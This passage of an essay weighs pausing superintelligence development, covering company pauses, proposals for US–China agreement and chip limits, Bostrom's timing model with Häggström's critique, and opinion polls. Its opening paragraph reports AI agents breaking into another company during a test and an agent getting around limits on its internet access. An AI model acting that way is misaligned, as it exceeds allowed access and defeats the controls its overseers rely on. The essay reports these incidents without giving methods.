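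Companies have nevertheless paused AI work for short periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would then pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

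Anthropic announced its latest delay on 30 November, though no accident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, to begin the main training of its next flagship model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is using the time to move engineers to safety and security work, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with their progress. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei also wants federal law to require outside testing and to let a regulator block the release of models that are too dangerous. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

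These delays show that a company can stop training a profitable technology, which is more than many critics of relinquishment expected. But each company chose when to stop and can resume whenever it likes. Amodei doesn't want a general halt. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be safe.

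Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Eli Lifland works, had already proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Lifland thinks a slowdown in one country would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Neither he nor Amodei can yet prove how long the safety problem would take to solve, but if Amodei is right that companies can solve it fairly soon, a domestic slowdown might be enough.

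An agreement between the two countries could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nautilus describes a plan that might make such an agreement easier to enforce. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Users could keep their chatbots, but developers would not get the new hardware they need to train more powerful systems.

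The most advanced AI, unlike the weapons Joy feared, requires huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make, and the plan takes advantage of this. In this respect AI is more like a nuclear bomb than an engineered virus. That advantage could disappear if researchers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power, and developers already own many suitable chips. The United States and China would also have to agree, and both governments have so far refused to slow AI down through regulation.

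### What a delay would cost

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because the patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

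His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33 percent.

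When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shortest when safety research progresses very quickly or very slowly, because people then either don't need to wait long or gain little by waiting. He favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

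His figure for daily deaths gives a rough way to judge a delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent and that another year of research would lower it to 15 percent should want to wait. The argument supports hurrying only if the risk is already low or research is doing little to reduce it.

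The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's case for acceleration abhorrent. Life expectancy is a poor guide to such a choice. Maximising it would mean accepting a 96 percent chance that everybody dies if the other 4 percent brought very long lives, and many people would refuse that gamble for themselves, let alone for their children. The calculation also gives no weight to unborn people, who would lose their chance to live if humanity died out.

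Bostrom says he considered only the interests of people alive today and left future generations for later work. A reply in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, apparently his, says he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered. It adds that people have a reason to wait longer if they care about their children's future and to hurry if they care about their parents. Because the paper doesn't weigh everything that matters, it is best read as a reminder that delay harms people.

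### What the public wants

Americans were wary of enhancement before the recent alarm about AI. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults whether widespread use of brain implants that let people process information far more quickly and accurately would be good or bad for society. In the results, published in 2022, 56 percent said bad, 13 percent said good, and the rest weren't sure. People were more open to preventing illness than to raising mental abilities, but they were still evenly divided on editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce its risk of serious disease, with 30 percent on each side and many undecided.

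Polls on AI find strong support for caution. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure includes both people who would accept the technology under those conditions and people who would always reject it. The institute was campaigning for a ban, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

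Gallup asked 3,128 American adults a more general question in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Supporting safety rules is much easier than supporting a ten-year halt, so the result doesn't show that most people would back Joy or Lifland. The question mentioned slower AI development but not a possible delay to medical treatments, which is the main harm in Bostrom's argument.
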